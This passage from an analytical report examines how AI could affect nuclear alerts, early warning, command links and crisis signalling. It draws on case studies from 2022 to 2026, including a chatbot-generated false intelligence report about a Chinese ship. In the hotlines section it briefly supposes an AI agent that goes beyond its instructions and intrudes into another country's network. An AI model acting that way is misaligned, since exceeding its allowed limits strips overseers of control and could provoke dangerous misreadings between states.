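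Merging the data could also add a new kind of error, because sensors that are physically separate would now rely on the same software. In the earlier example, two independent warning systems gave false alarms at the same time about once in a million days, and an alarm from both was 99 percent likely to be real. Suppose one program now processes both feeds and, once in 100,000 days, adds a nonexistent missile to both. The two systems would then give false alarms together 11 times as often, and the chance that an alarm from both is real would fall to about 90 percent. Officers who still thought the sensors were independent would overestimate that chance.

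Uncertainty is most easily lost when software combines many sources into one number. The Pentagon has certified its current warning satellites for nuclear use through a formal process meant to ensure that they work exactly as intended, even under attack. It is now adding many cheaper satellites, and Hays asks how commanders should weigh the lower-quality data from sensors without that certification. A confidence score of 85 percent could come from one excellent satellite or ten mediocre ones. The Defense Innovation Unit asks bidders to show the software's reasoning and the origin of its data. This would help an analyst, but a president on a ten-minute call will probably hear only the score.

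Agahi points out that an AI system may detect a launch but lack the knowledge of the political and military situation needed to decide whether the missile is a genuine threat.

An alert can come long before the president has to decide whether to launch. In a scenario that Hays uses to explain NC3, diplomacy between NATO and Russia has collapsed. According to intelligence reports, Russia has raised its alert level and is dispersing its mobile missiles, and American satellites detect heat that could come from launch preparations. No missile has left the ground, but the United States starts moving up through its DEFCON levels, with the Joint Chiefs coordinating the changes. Hays warns that automated pattern recognition could flag ambiguous signals and "trigger premature alerts".

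Russia's dispersal is one of the first warning signs in this scenario. If both sides used software that counted the other's dispersal as evidence of a coming attack, each side would raise the other's estimate of the risk of attack by dispersing forces to protect them. A person can make the same mistake, but software could make it within seconds and at every command post at once.

### Warning hours or days ahead

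Predicting an attack early enough for mobile launchers to disperse is much harder for AI than recognising a missile plume. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) studied this problem in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, written for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, and the Alan Turing Institute in Britain. They reviewed recent research and commercial tools, interviewed officials and experts in both countries, and concluded that no AI system at the time could reliably predict where a geopolitical crisis would break out.

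They saw promise in using AI to track signs of rising conflict risk across more data than analysts can read, and to quickly set out possible outcomes after a sudden shock. The second use might help a leader who has just learned that a rival's launchers are moving and wants to consider explanations other than an attack.

The assessment dates from April 2025, several generations of models ago, so it is a poor guide to what the best systems can do now. There seems to be no comparable public test of newer systems on this task. But the two obstacles Balakrishnan and colleagues identified do not depend much on how capable the model is. Wars between major powers are rare, so there are few cases to learn from, and the decision to attack may rest with one person who acts on impulse or hides their intentions well. They expected better data to help more than further AI research. Better data would not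 necessarily solve the second problem, because a decision cannot be detected before the leader has made it.

Balakrishnan and colleagues mention two reported successes. AI from a company called Rhombus Power reportedly predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and an American military system, Raven Sentry, predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan. But the Taliban attacked often enough to leave patterns, and the invasion of Ukraine followed months of visible troop movements, so both are weak tests of whether AI could detect a nuclear attack prepared in secret. A state that relied on such a system to keep its launchers in garrison would also need it to be right when it reports that no attack is coming, and successful predictions of attacks do not show how often it would be.

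### AI outside the nuclear system

Even if a government kept AI out of NC3 entirely, AI could still shape its nuclear decisions. Shanahan argues that intelligence sensors, conventional weapons and decision-support software all contribute to the information given to nuclear decision-makers, who may not know that AI helped produce it.

Suppose image-recognition software labels three vehicles near a garrison as probable missile launchers. An analyst reports increased activity at the site. A language model condenses that report and 40 others into a page, and an adviser reduces the page to two sentences for the president. If there are four such steps and each has an 80 percent chance of keeping the word "probable", the word reaches the president only 41 percent of the time. People also drop caveats when they summarize, but a president can ask a human analyst how sure they are. The president may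 not think to question a label if nobody in the room knows it came from a machine.

Shanahan thinks large language models are a more immediate danger than their distance from nuclear weapons suggests, because government agencies are already testing them for ordinary work. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. This seems sensible and fairly easy, although it would miss AI used several steps before the assessment. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many more conventional systems feed into them, so tracing all of AI's influence would be a large job.

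His argument is strongest for alerts. By the time a president is considering nuclear use, many people are checking the evidence. The intelligence behind an early, precautionary alert is likely to get less scrutiny, because an alert looks reversible and officials may consider it prudent. The same systems could also prevent an alert, for example by showing that a rival's launchers have not left their shelters.

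### Keeping contact with the forces

Leaders also need to know that their orders will arrive. American orders travel over telephone lines, undersea cables, satellites and radio aircraft, and some of these links use commercial networks. Cortino and Murphy report that experts often question how many of the links would survive an attack. Leaders who trust the links can leave bombers on the ground and submarines in port, because they can still order them to move later. If leaders expect to lose contact, they may feel that today is their last chance to give any order, and may raise the alert level or hand authority to commanders in the field, as many vulnerable teams did in the cyber war game.

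In peacetime, each British prime minister writes "letters of last resort" that tell submarine captains what to do if all communication is lost. The instructions are already on board, so a prime minister who is losing contact with the submarines does not need to send new ones in a hurry. Hays finds no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar.

AI could help keep communication links open. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has been developing software agents that defend networks without human direction, and Hays expects such tools to detect jamming or intrusion and reroute messages faster than people could. Finding the cause of a failure may be just as valuable. In October 2010, a hardware fault cut launch crews in Wyoming off from 50 Minuteman missiles for most of an hour. Had this happened in a crisis, commanders would have wondered whether an attack was starting.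 Software that traced the fault in a minute would have given them much less reason to raise the alert level. Hays rates this sort of routine monitoring as low risk.

Rerouting is riskier. Hays warns that software that picks the fastest working path could leave out someone who is supposed to take part in the decision, shifting authority without anyone having chosen to. The software could also become a single point of failure. Suppose a leader has five links to a missile base, each with a 30 percent chance of failing in an attack. If they fail independently, the chance of losing all five is about 0.24 percent. Now suppose new software cuts each link's chance of failing to 20 percent, but an enemy has a 1 percent chance of breaking into the software and shutting down all five links. The chance of losing all five rises to about 1 percent, even though each link is more reliable. One remedy is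 to keep a few old-fashioned links that the software does not control.

Cortino and Murphy think attackers could also use AI-enabled cyberattacks to harass parts of NC3 in ways that look like the start of an attack on the whole system, perhaps with false evidence about who is responsible. An American president might then raise the alert level against the wrong country.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network in every completed run, with safeguards off and nobody defending the network. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 5, 2026) said that each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but that they saw no immediate threat to the public. Neither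 document was about nuclear systems, and outsiders cannot tell what, if anything, the findings mean for the closed networks that carry nuclear orders.

Another danger is that the main American satellites for nuclear orders mostly carry conventional military communications. An enemy that jammed them to disrupt troops in a regional war would also cut one of the president's links to nuclear forces, and might not realise how that looked in Washington. The Space Force plans to replace these satellites by the 2030s, and the Air Force expects its new airborne command post in the mid to late 2030s. For several years, an American president's confidence in the links will depend largely on old equipment.

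### What the pledges cover

American, British and French officials have promised for several years to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. In a 2022 working paper for the United Nations, the three governments promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, but did not mention AI. As Shanahan notes, the State Department put similar language into a draft of its declaration on military AI, but the final version does not refer to nuclear weapons. In the defence act for 2025, Congress included a policy statement that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

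In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is not binding. Two years later, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen. According to China's account, quoted by Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". According to a Voice of America report that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this.

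Bessent's version is the only one that would clearly apply to an alert, because an alert is a military decision even when nobody intends to use a weapon. It is also the least formal. The written pledges concern nuclear use. Suppose decision-support software estimates a 70 percent chance of an attack within two days and recommends dispersing the launchers, and the leader signs the order without asking how the software reached that figure. The leader has kept every written pledge, because a human made the decision and no weapon was used, but the rival still sees that the launchers have left their garrisons.

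Extending the pledges to alerts would help only a little if it just meant that a person had to sign off on them. Kimball points out that the nuclear-armed states have no agreed definition of human control and no way of holding each other to one. A more useful rule might bar governments from raising their nuclear readiness based on an AI assessment until people have checked the underlying evidence. Rivals could not verify compliance, but a government might adopt the rule for its own protection.

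### Reviews, hotlines and notifications

Fail-safe reviews are independent, periodic checks of how a country's nuclear systems could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The United States carried one out in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in 2021. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to hold new reviews that cover AI, because older ones were able to assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. Reviewers could usefully look for mistaken alerts as well as mistaken launches, for example by feeding false data into a copy of the warning software and seeing how far up the chain of command it gets before someone questions it.

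Kimball proposes "firebreaks", automatic blocks in command systems against AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. A firebreak could be as simple as preventing software from passing a change of alert level to the forces without a human order. This would stop an error from reaching the bases on its own, though the software could still give bad advice. Kimball also proposes that military officials report regularly on how they use AI in nuclear operations.

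Hotlines let a leader explain an alert or ask about a rival's. Washington and Moscow set theirs up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A 1971 agreement also requires them to tell each other at once about signs of interference with their warning systems or related communications, if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. The negotiators had older kinds of interference in mind, but the wording seems to fit a cyberattack well.

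A hotline is useful only if somebody answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). It is unclear whether the channel covers military incidents. If it does, China could use it to ask whether an intrusion into one of its networks was an American operation or the work of an AI agent that had gone beyond its instructions. In a crisis, Chinese officials might not believe the answer.

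The United States and Russia also have agreements that make some routine military activity easier to recognise. Since 1988, each has had to give at least 24 hours' notice of test launches of its long-range ballistic missiles, and since 1989, two weeks' notice of one major exercise a year that involves heavy bombers. These agreements remained in force when New START expired. When Russia suspended its participation in that treaty in 2023, both governments said they would keep giving notice of missile launches.

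Most of the other routine data is no longer shared. The two countries stopped exchanging New START notifications about individual missiles and launchers in 2023, and they have had no obligation to resume since the treaty expired in February 2026. Kimball wrote in September 2026 that the Trump administration had not engaged constructively with Russia or China on nuclear weapons since the expiry. Losing these records also makes AI less useful for reassurance, because developers need them to train software to recognize ordinary activity.

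START, the 1991 treaty that preceded New START, set a precedent for giving notice of a dispersal itself. It allowed either side to disperse its forces in a crisis to protect them, but required it to notify the other soon afterwards. No agreement now in force between the United States and Russia requires this. A notice could be false, and a government planning to attack would certainly send a false one. But a rival that received a notice while the first launchers were still leaving could check the explanation against its satellite images and would have someone to call.

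## Recent crises: what has been observed since 2022

Four episodes since 2022 show how governments have behaved with some of these technologies in use. In two, Russia announced higher readiness or moved nuclear-capable bombers between bases. In the other two, there is no public evidence that any nuclear forces changed their posture.

| Episode | Technology present | What forces did | Strength of the link |
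|---|---|---|---|
| Russian alert order, February 2022 | American surveillance of Russian forces | Russia announced higher readiness and held exercises; the United States kept its alert level | Plausible for American restraint; any role for AI unknown |
| Drone attack on Russian bombers, June 2025 | Cheap drones with autopilots and perhaps some AI | Russia moved bombers to distant bases | Strong for the drones, weak for AI |
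| India–Pakistan fighting, May 2025 | Drones, precise missiles, false claims online | Conventional strikes; no confirmed nuclear movement | Weak |
| Chinese ship, spring 2026 | A chatbot used by an intelligence analyst | American forces prepared to board the ship | Strong for the boarding; no nuclear alert reported |

### Russia's alert order of February 2022

On February 27, 2022, three days after invading Ukraine, President Putin ordered Russia's nuclear forces into what he called a special mode of combat duty. He blamed Western sanctions and aggressive statements by Western officials. The next day the defence ministry said the missile forces and the Northern and Pacific Fleets were on "enhanced" combat duty.

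The Pentagon did not know what the phrase in Putin's order meant. A senior defence official told Stewart and Ali of Reuters on February 28 that it was not a term the Americans knew from Russian nuclear doctrine. American military leaders had learned of the order from Putin's public announcement. The United States closely watches Russia's warhead storage sites, bombers, missile forces and submarines, but the official had seen no noticeable "muscle movements". The White House said it saw no reason to change American alert levels, according to Michigan Public's *As Russia's Ukraine war intensifies, some warn nuclear escalation is possible* (2022). Everstine's *No Changes To Nuclear Posture After Putin’s Warning, STRATCOM Says* reported that the head of US Strategic Command had not recommended a change either, more than two days after the order.

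Russia may have carried out the order in full without moving anything. *Special Mode Of Combat Duty* (2022), from the Russian research organisation PIR Center, says experts believed the order meant organisational measures, such as strengthening duty shifts. Satellite images would not show a few extra officers in a command post.

Some Russian forces did move on March 1, when a Yars exercise took place in the Irkutsk region and Northern Fleet submarine crews began exercises in the Barents Sea. The United States still kept its posture unchanged. It also called off a routine intercontinental missile test for fear of misinterpretation, according to Ethik und Militär's *Competition in risk taking* (2022), and asked Russia for a special communication line to reduce the risk of incidents. So American restraint did not require Russian forces to stay still. American analysts had presumably watched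 many such exercises before and could compare these with them.

Better surveillance makes it easier to stay calm because seeing no attack preparations becomes stronger evidence that there are none. Suppose officials think there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is preparing a nuclear attack, and their sensors never give false alarms. If the sensors would detect half of all real preparations, seeing none lowers the chance to about 2.6 percent. If they would detect 90 percent, it falls to about 0.5 percent. A president might order a precautionary alert at 2.6 percent but not at 0.5 percent.

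It is harder to show that surveillance is why Washington held back in 2022. President Biden had ruled out fighting Russia in Ukraine within hours of the invasion, before Russia's alert order and before anyone had looked for its effects. The United States also had submarines at sea, so it had little to gain from dispersing anything. Horovitz and Arndt (2022), in *Russia’s Catch-all Nuclear Rhetoric in Its War against Ukraine*, could not determine whether Western governments stayed out of the war because of Russia's nuclear threats or would have stayed out anyway. The effect of surveillance is hard to isolate for the same reason. These accounts also do not mention AI, and Reuters noted that the American military had built much of its intelligence collection to spy on the Soviet Union.

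### Words and movements over three years

Horovitz later helped to build the most detailed public record of nuclear signalling in the war, a dataset from the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP) and the Peace Research Center Prague. *Documentation Nuclear Escalation Dynamics* (Horovitz and Smetana, 2026) describes the dataset, which runs from autumn 2021 to January 2025. It contains 452 coded items, according to the Peace Research Center Prague. Researchers sorted them into eight types of Russian signal and eight types of Western signal. One type is physical actions, which covers nuclear exercises, missile tests and non-routine movements of launchers. Another is Western assessments, such as a statement that Russia's nuclear posture has not changed.

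The centre's summary, *Chronological tracing of nuclear signalling between Russia and NATO during Ukraine war*, reports that most of the Russian signals were warnings that the war could get out of control. Horovitz and Smetana compare such warnings to Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance". Western governments mostly tried to deter nuclear use, reinforce the norm against it and calm the situation. CSIS's *The Long Shadow*, which draws on a separate database of the war's first 18 months, found that Russian officials noticeably adjusted their nuclear signals at key points.

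Surveillance let officials compare Russia's statements about nuclear weapons with what its forces were doing. During the first seven months of the war, Western officials repeatedly confirmed that Russia had made no physical preparations to use nuclear weapons. They were still worried in September 2022, when Russia was losing ground and suggested it might use nuclear weapons to defend territory it was annexing. Washington responded with private and public warnings. Images of inactive storage sites could show that Putin was not ready to use the warheads that week, but officials could not infer from them what he would do if his army collapsed.

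When Russia did make visible preparations, it usually presented them as exercises. In the summer of 2024, it practised using its shorter-range nuclear forces in an exercise that began by raising readiness. Kristensen and colleagues report that the exercise included loading a MiG-31 fighter with what appeared to be a nuclear air-to-air missile. Mark Schneider's *Russia's May 2026 Nuclear Exercise* (2026) reports that Russia held another nuclear exercise in May 2026 and flew nuclear-capable bombers near NATO territory in June. Such exercises can disguise a real alert, but they also give analysts more examples of what an alert looks like.

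Emerging technology may also have contributed indirectly to Russia's nuclear threats. *False Sense of Supremacy* (2023) argues that new weapons made Russian leaders overconfident before the invasion, and that Moscow relied more on nuclear threats when those weapons failed to bring victory. The argument fits the later threats better than it fits the alert order, which came on the fourth day of the war, when the campaign had only begun to go wrong. Russian leaders also had other reasons for overconfidence, including a poor understanding of Ukraine.

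### The drone attack on Russia's bombers

On June 1, 2025, more than 100 small Ukrainian drones flew out of containers on lorries parked near Russian air bases. They attacked four bases, including Olenya in the Arctic and Belaya in Siberia. A lorry heading for a fifth, Ukrainka in the Far East, caught fire on the way. Ukraine's security service had spent about a year and a half preparing the operation, which it called Spiderweb, and each drone cost less than $1,000, according to The Insider's *Caught in the “Spiderweb”* (2025).

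Ukraine first claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, puts the likely losses at 11 bombers and a cargo plane. The bombers were seven intercontinental-range Tu-95MS and four shorter-range Tu-22M3. American officials thought around ten aircraft were destroyed. Other aircraft were damaged, and The Insider estimates that the attack put 12 to 14 bombers out of service, at least temporarily. Outsiders could check the claims quickly because a commercial radar satellite imaged Olenya on June 3. Janes (2025) counted four destroyed Tu-95MS in the images.

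The drones were partly automated, but it is unclear how much AI contributed. They used ArduPilot, a free autopilot popular with hobbyists, which let them continue on their path when their pilots lost the signal. It could also fly them to planned points, where they could carry on or wait for further commands. Lawfare found no support for claims that the drones were fully autonomous. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) cites reports suggesting that Ukraine had used old Russian aircraft in museums to train software to find the bombers' weak spots.

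The bombers were vulnerable mainly because they were parked close together in the open and Ukraine had smuggled the drones to within a short flight of them. Pilots with a reliable signal could probably have done much of the same damage without AI. Better autonomy would matter more in a future attack if the defender jammed the signal.

Moscow did not respond with nuclear weapons, and there was no public sign of a wider nuclear alert. The attack hardly affected Russia's ability to retaliate. Seven bombers were about 1 percent of the 540 deployed long-range launchers in Russia's last declaration, in 2022, and its submarines and silo missiles were untouched. Starchak (2025), in *Ukraine’s Drone Attack on Russia’s Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications*, concludes that such attacks in a local conventional war will not provoke a nuclear response. Starchak considers the bombers legitimate targets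 because Russia had been using them to launch conventional missiles at Ukraine. The conclusion seems fair for this attack, but one case is limited evidence for a general rule. An attack by the United States, or one that damaged submarines in port, could have frightened Moscow much more.

A nuclear alert would not have protected the bombers. Crews waiting beside the runway can take off before missiles arrive if they have warning, but drones launched from a lorry near the fence give almost none. Starchak thinks Russia could not keep bombers ready for immediate take-off because it has too few warning satellites and no radars outside its territory. Keeping them in the air would wear out the aircraft and crews, so Russia's remaining option was to move the bombers.

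### Where the bombers went

To escape repeated drone attacks on Engels, near the Volga, Russia had moved some of its bombers to Belaya and Olenya, bases that Ukraine then attacked in June. The greater distance from Ukraine would have helped against drones flying from Ukrainian territory, but it made little difference against drones brought in by road.

Within days of the June attack, the Tu-160s, Russia's largest bombers, had left both bases, according to satellite images analysed by AviVector, a group that tracks aircraft from public sources (The Moscow Times, 2025). Two had gone to Anadyr, across the Bering Strait from Alaska, three to the Kamchatka peninsula and three to Tatarstan, east of Moscow.

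Imagery since then shows that only the Tu-160s were dispersed in the usual sense. They are still scattered, with three to five usually at Ukrainka, one or two at Engels and sometimes three near Anadyr, according to Kristensen and colleagues. A large majority of the Tu-95s are now together at Ukrainka. This protects them from the threat Russia has just experienced, because Ukrainka is farther from towns and highways than Belaya, according to Militarnyi's *Only One-Third of Russia’s Tu-160M Fleet Used in Strikes Against Ukraine*. But it also leaves more of them exposed to a single missile attack.

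Russia has few other places to base its heavy bombers. Only about a quarter of its roughly 100 military airfields have the 3,000-metre runways the bombers need, and Starchak says only four were suitable as permanent bases. Russia had also built no shelters. A few days before the attack, officials showed the defence minister a model of a fabric hangar, which would not have stopped the drones.

The Insider estimates that moving the aircraft has lengthened a Tu-95MS mission against Ukraine from four or five hours of flying to about 23. The engines are reportedly limited to 200 hours a year, which would allow only eight or nine such missions. Crews still arm and refuel the bombers at Engels or Olenya on the way, so each mission takes them back to an exposed base. Despite this, the bombers have flown more often than before the attack. An air force that also had to keep its bombers ready for nuclear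 war would find this hard to sustain.

This case is the best recent evidence that a new conventional threat can push nuclear-capable forces out of their usual bases. The bombers left within days, the images show where they went, and the reason was obvious. But they changed bases during a long war, with no sign that crews loaded nuclear weapons, so we can infer little from this case about how a leader would treat mobile launchers in a nuclear crisis.

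Moving bombers out of Ukraine's reach could also send an unintended signal. A bomber at Anadyr, for example, is safer from Ukraine but closer to the United States. In August 2023, after a drone destroyed a Tu-22M3 at Soltsy, in north-western Russia, the air force moved the base's other Tu-22M3s to Olenya, near NATO's borders. American and Norwegian analysts knew why the aircraft had come because they had read about the attacks. During a confrontation with NATO, the same flights could have looked like preparation for an attack.

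The attack has also interested the United States because all its nuclear-capable bombers are at three bases. The day after the attack, General David Allvin, then the Air Force chief of staff, told an industry conference that Americans might well wonder what they would do if somebody attacked them the same way.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

The fighting between India and Pakistan three weeks earlier had come closer to a nuclear crisis, because both countries have nuclear weapons. On April 22, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and attacked targets there on May 7. Over the next four days, both sides used missiles and large numbers of drones.

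On May 10, India struck several Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan in Rawalpindi. The base is near the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. An Indian planner could have seen Nur Khan as a base for transport and tanker aircraft, while a Pakistani officer at the headquarters might have wondered whether India was showing that it could hit the people who control the weapons.

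The same day, Pakistan's military said Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, the body that decides on nuclear use. Defence Minister Khawaja Asif then said no meeting had taken place and none was scheduled. The announcement may have been a signal to India, or to the United States, which was pressing for a ceasefire. India and Pakistan agreed to a ceasefire that afternoon.

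Nobody has published good evidence that either country moved warheads or launchers. At the end of May, General Sahir Shamshad Mirza, who chaired Pakistan's joint chiefs of staff, told Reuters that there had been no move towards nuclear weapons. He had reasons to say so even if it was untrue, since Pakistan wants to appear careful with its weapons. But Pakistan stores its warheads separately from their launchers, so a real alert would have involved convoys that American satellites might have seen. No reports of such convoys have emerged.

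False claims about nuclear sites also spread online. After strikes near the air base at Sargodha, people posted that India had hit a nuclear storage site in the nearby Kirana Hills and that radiation was leaking. On May 12, Air Marshal A. K. Bharti of the Indian Air Force denied that India had hit the hills. The International Atomic Energy Agency later said it had no information indicating a leak from any Pakistani nuclear facility.

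The rumours probably did not affect any decision about alerts, because they spread mostly after the ceasefire. They were also unlikely to fool Pakistan's leaders, who could telephone the site. If the story had spread two days earlier, Indian leaders would have known less than Pakistan's, and outsiders less still. Indian leaders would have known that they had not ordered an attack on the hills, but not whether a missile had gone astray or whether Pakistani commanders would now take the warheads out of storage.

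Technology was clearly important to the fighting, but its link to nuclear readiness is weak. The strikes may lead Pakistan to disperse its nuclear forces earlier in a future crisis, but there is no sign that they had this effect in 2025.

### The Chinese ship

The clearest recent case of an AI error affecting a military operation has no known connection with nuclear alerts. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed on September 18 that the report was wrong (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

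According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), which recounts CNN's story, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and found the error.

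The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. An analyst reading a chatbot's answer on a screen can see that it needs checking, but once the answer is in the usual format of an intelligence report, it looks as if somebody has already checked it. The commanders who sent the aircraft seem not to have known that the answer came from a chatbot, much like the hypothetical president in the previous section who never learns that a label came from a machine.

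Intelligence agencies can make this kind of mistake without AI. In 1993, the United States insisted that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After a long standoff at sea, inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found no such ingredients. The chatbot may have made such errors easier to make and harder to notice, but one incident cannot show whether they have become more common. Nobody has published how many correct reports analysts have written with the same tools.

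One of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war", but that is hard to assess. China might have protested and demanded compensation, as governments usually do when someone boards their ships, or it might have put its forces on alert if sailors had died. CNN's story and the accounts based on it report no nuclear alert by either country.

Officials had time to find the mistake because reaching and boarding a ship takes hours. An order to disperse mobile launchers would often leave similar time to check the evidence, but a warning of missiles in flight would not. Schuler notes that American military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and have no single standard for verifying the systems' output. The officials who caught this error may have been more careful than their procedures required.

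### When anyone can watch

Governments used to be almost the only ones who could track another country's forces from day to day. Now AviVector tracks Russian bombers, and private companies have begun to sell similar information about American forces. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* described companies that use AI to combine satellite images, flight data and ship transponder signals. One of them, MizarVision, published images of American aircraft gathering at bases in the Middle East before the war with Iran. Another, Jing'an Technology, said it had followed more than 100 American warships and recorded over 100,000 movements in a few days.

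American officials and intelligence experts disagree about how much these companies can do. A person familiar with MizarVision said it had no real-time access to American satellite images. Jing'an posted what it claimed was a recording of communications between two B-2 stealth bombers, then deleted it. Analysts pointed out that the American operation to capture Venezuela's President Maduro surprised Beijing, although MizarVision claims to have tracked the build-up months ahead.

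Counting aircraft on a runway can reveal some kinds of dispersal, and it is much easier than intercepting a stealth bomber's radio. If American bombers scattered to smaller airfields in a crisis, pictures of the empty bases could be on social media within hours. Rival leaders who did not respond would then have to explain why to their own public. In 1973, Brezhnev was able to leave the American alert unanswered after a private argument in the Politburo. A Russian president might find that harder if millions of people had seen the photographs.

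Forces may also move because they are being tracked. When reporters asked Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth whether adversaries were giving Iran intelligence on American forces, he said that "ultimately we move things around". He was talking about conventional forces in a war, but if nuclear forces responded the same way in a crisis, they would be dispersing.

Individuals can now do some of this work with general-purpose AI. Schuler reports that Anthropic stopped a user linked to Iran who had used its Claude models to help build software for tracking American naval forces from public information. But public tracking can also calm people, because anyone who doubts a rumour that a country's bombers have left their bases can look for a recent satellite image, if a company will sell one. Vantor, an American satellite company, told reporters that it limits requests for images of areas where American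 and allied forces are operating. These limits protect the forces, but in a crisis they could also withhold images that would disprove such a rumour.

A photograph is less reassuring if people think it might be fake. In August 2026, Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, warned that deception using AI was eroding leaders' confidence in digital information. His staff had shown him fakes that most people could not have told from the real thing. Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* also quotes a military official who expected every source of information to become "increasingly suspect".

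Bradley was mostly worried about adversaries, including AI agents that might break into American systems and alter the data. A few weeks later, CNN reported that an analyst in his own command had circulated a false report with no adversary involved. Checking where the report came from would not have exposed the error, because an American analyst did send it.

Doubt about information could lead a leader to delay dispersing nuclear forces or to disperse them sooner. A leader who no longer trusts images of a rival's launchers on the move may wait for better evidence, while one who no longer trusts images of launchers parked in their garrisons may disperse to be safe. Governments with their own satellites have some protection against forged images, because a forger would have to break into the satellite network or the software that processes its images. Pakistan and North Korea have fewer satellites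 and would depend more on images from other countries and companies.

### Gaps in the evidence

The public evidence is better for bombers than for other nuclear forces, because analysts can count bombers in commercial satellite images. If Russia had responded to the drone attack by quietly raising the readiness of its missile crews, images of the Ukrainka bomber base would not show it.

Official statements fill some of the gaps, but governments can also use them to influence a crisis. When the White House said in 2022 that it saw no need to change its alert level, it was describing its intelligence and trying to calm the crisis. Horovitz and Smetana count such assessments as signals in their dataset. They use public sources, so the dataset omits private messages and secret intelligence unless journalists later reveal them. They also acknowledge that sorting the signals involves subjective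 judgement, and that treating "the West" as one actor hides disagreements among allies.

The account of the ship incident relies almost entirely on four anonymous people who spoke to CNN. Later articles, including AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026), repeat CNN's account without independently confirming it. Only two of the four described armed personnel preparing to board. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not answer its questions. The basic story is plausible, but no public document shows how close the US came to boarding the ship or how many officers doubted the report.

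Even with better records, it would be difficult to separate the effect of technology from other causes. In February 2022, the United States had good surveillance, secure submarines and a president determined to stay out of the war. Any one of these might have been enough to keep the US alert level unchanged. Researchers would need a similar crisis in which one of them was missing, and there are few. Declassified files may eventually help, though historians still disagree about the purpose of the American alert of 1969.

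## Expert judgement: surveys and disagreements

Researchers can rarely isolate the effect of technology in recent crises, so they have also asked experts what they expect. Some of these experts have run nuclear forces or read classified intelligence, and their opinions may reflect evidence that nobody can publish. But most researchers asked about nuclear risk in general, so applying the answers to alerts and dispersal requires some inference.

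### Surveys from before ChatGPT

*Weapons of Mass Distortion* (Favaro, 2021), a report for King's College London, seems to contain the first structured ranking of emerging technologies by their effect on crisis stability. It scored each technology on how much it would affect stability and on how feasible it was. A single score would hide the difference between a sensor that could find every submarine, which would matter enormously but may never exist, and forged video, which matters less but is easy to make.

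Favaro also grouped the technologies by how they affect decision-makers. Some distort the information leaders rely on, and others shorten the time they have to decide. The report's title suggests that distortion was the main worry. However, according to King's College London's *New study analyses impact of emerging technology on nuclear safety*, the report also argued that AI could support stability by quickly turning large amounts of data into usable intelligence.

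Readers can infer little about alerts from a ranking of technologies by their effect on crisis stability unless the experts explain their scores. Suppose ten experts rate satellites that track mobile launchers on a scale from −5 (very destabilising) to +5. Five give −4 because they expect the satellites to frighten the launchers' owner, and five give +4 because they expect them to reassure the rival. The average is zero, the same as for a technology that everyone considers irrelevant. Even experts who agree on −4 may disagree about alerts, with one expecting the owner to rush the launchers out of garrison and another expecting it to leave them there and rely on launch on warning.

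Distorting information has become much easier since 2021. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Peter W. Singer, an American writer on military technology, notes that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images online and helped to spread them. This supports the survey's concern about distorted information, but there is no public case of a forged image leading a government to alert its nuclear forces.

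Researchers in Hamburg published a broader survey in 2022, *Forecasting the Future Impact of Emerging Technologies on International Stability*. They used STREAM, a method for comparing technologies by their likely effects and the obstacles to adopting them. Both surveys predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so the experts who scored AI were probably not picturing an analyst who asks a chatbot about a ship's cargo and turns the answer into an intelligence report.

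### What 32 specialists told the Nuclear Threat Initiative

*Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports more recent opinions from interviews with 32 specialists. It sorts their answers into three risks and three opportunities, and presents them as a range of opinions, not a consensus. It mostly uses "several" or "numerous" instead of counts, so readers can't tell which opinions were most common.

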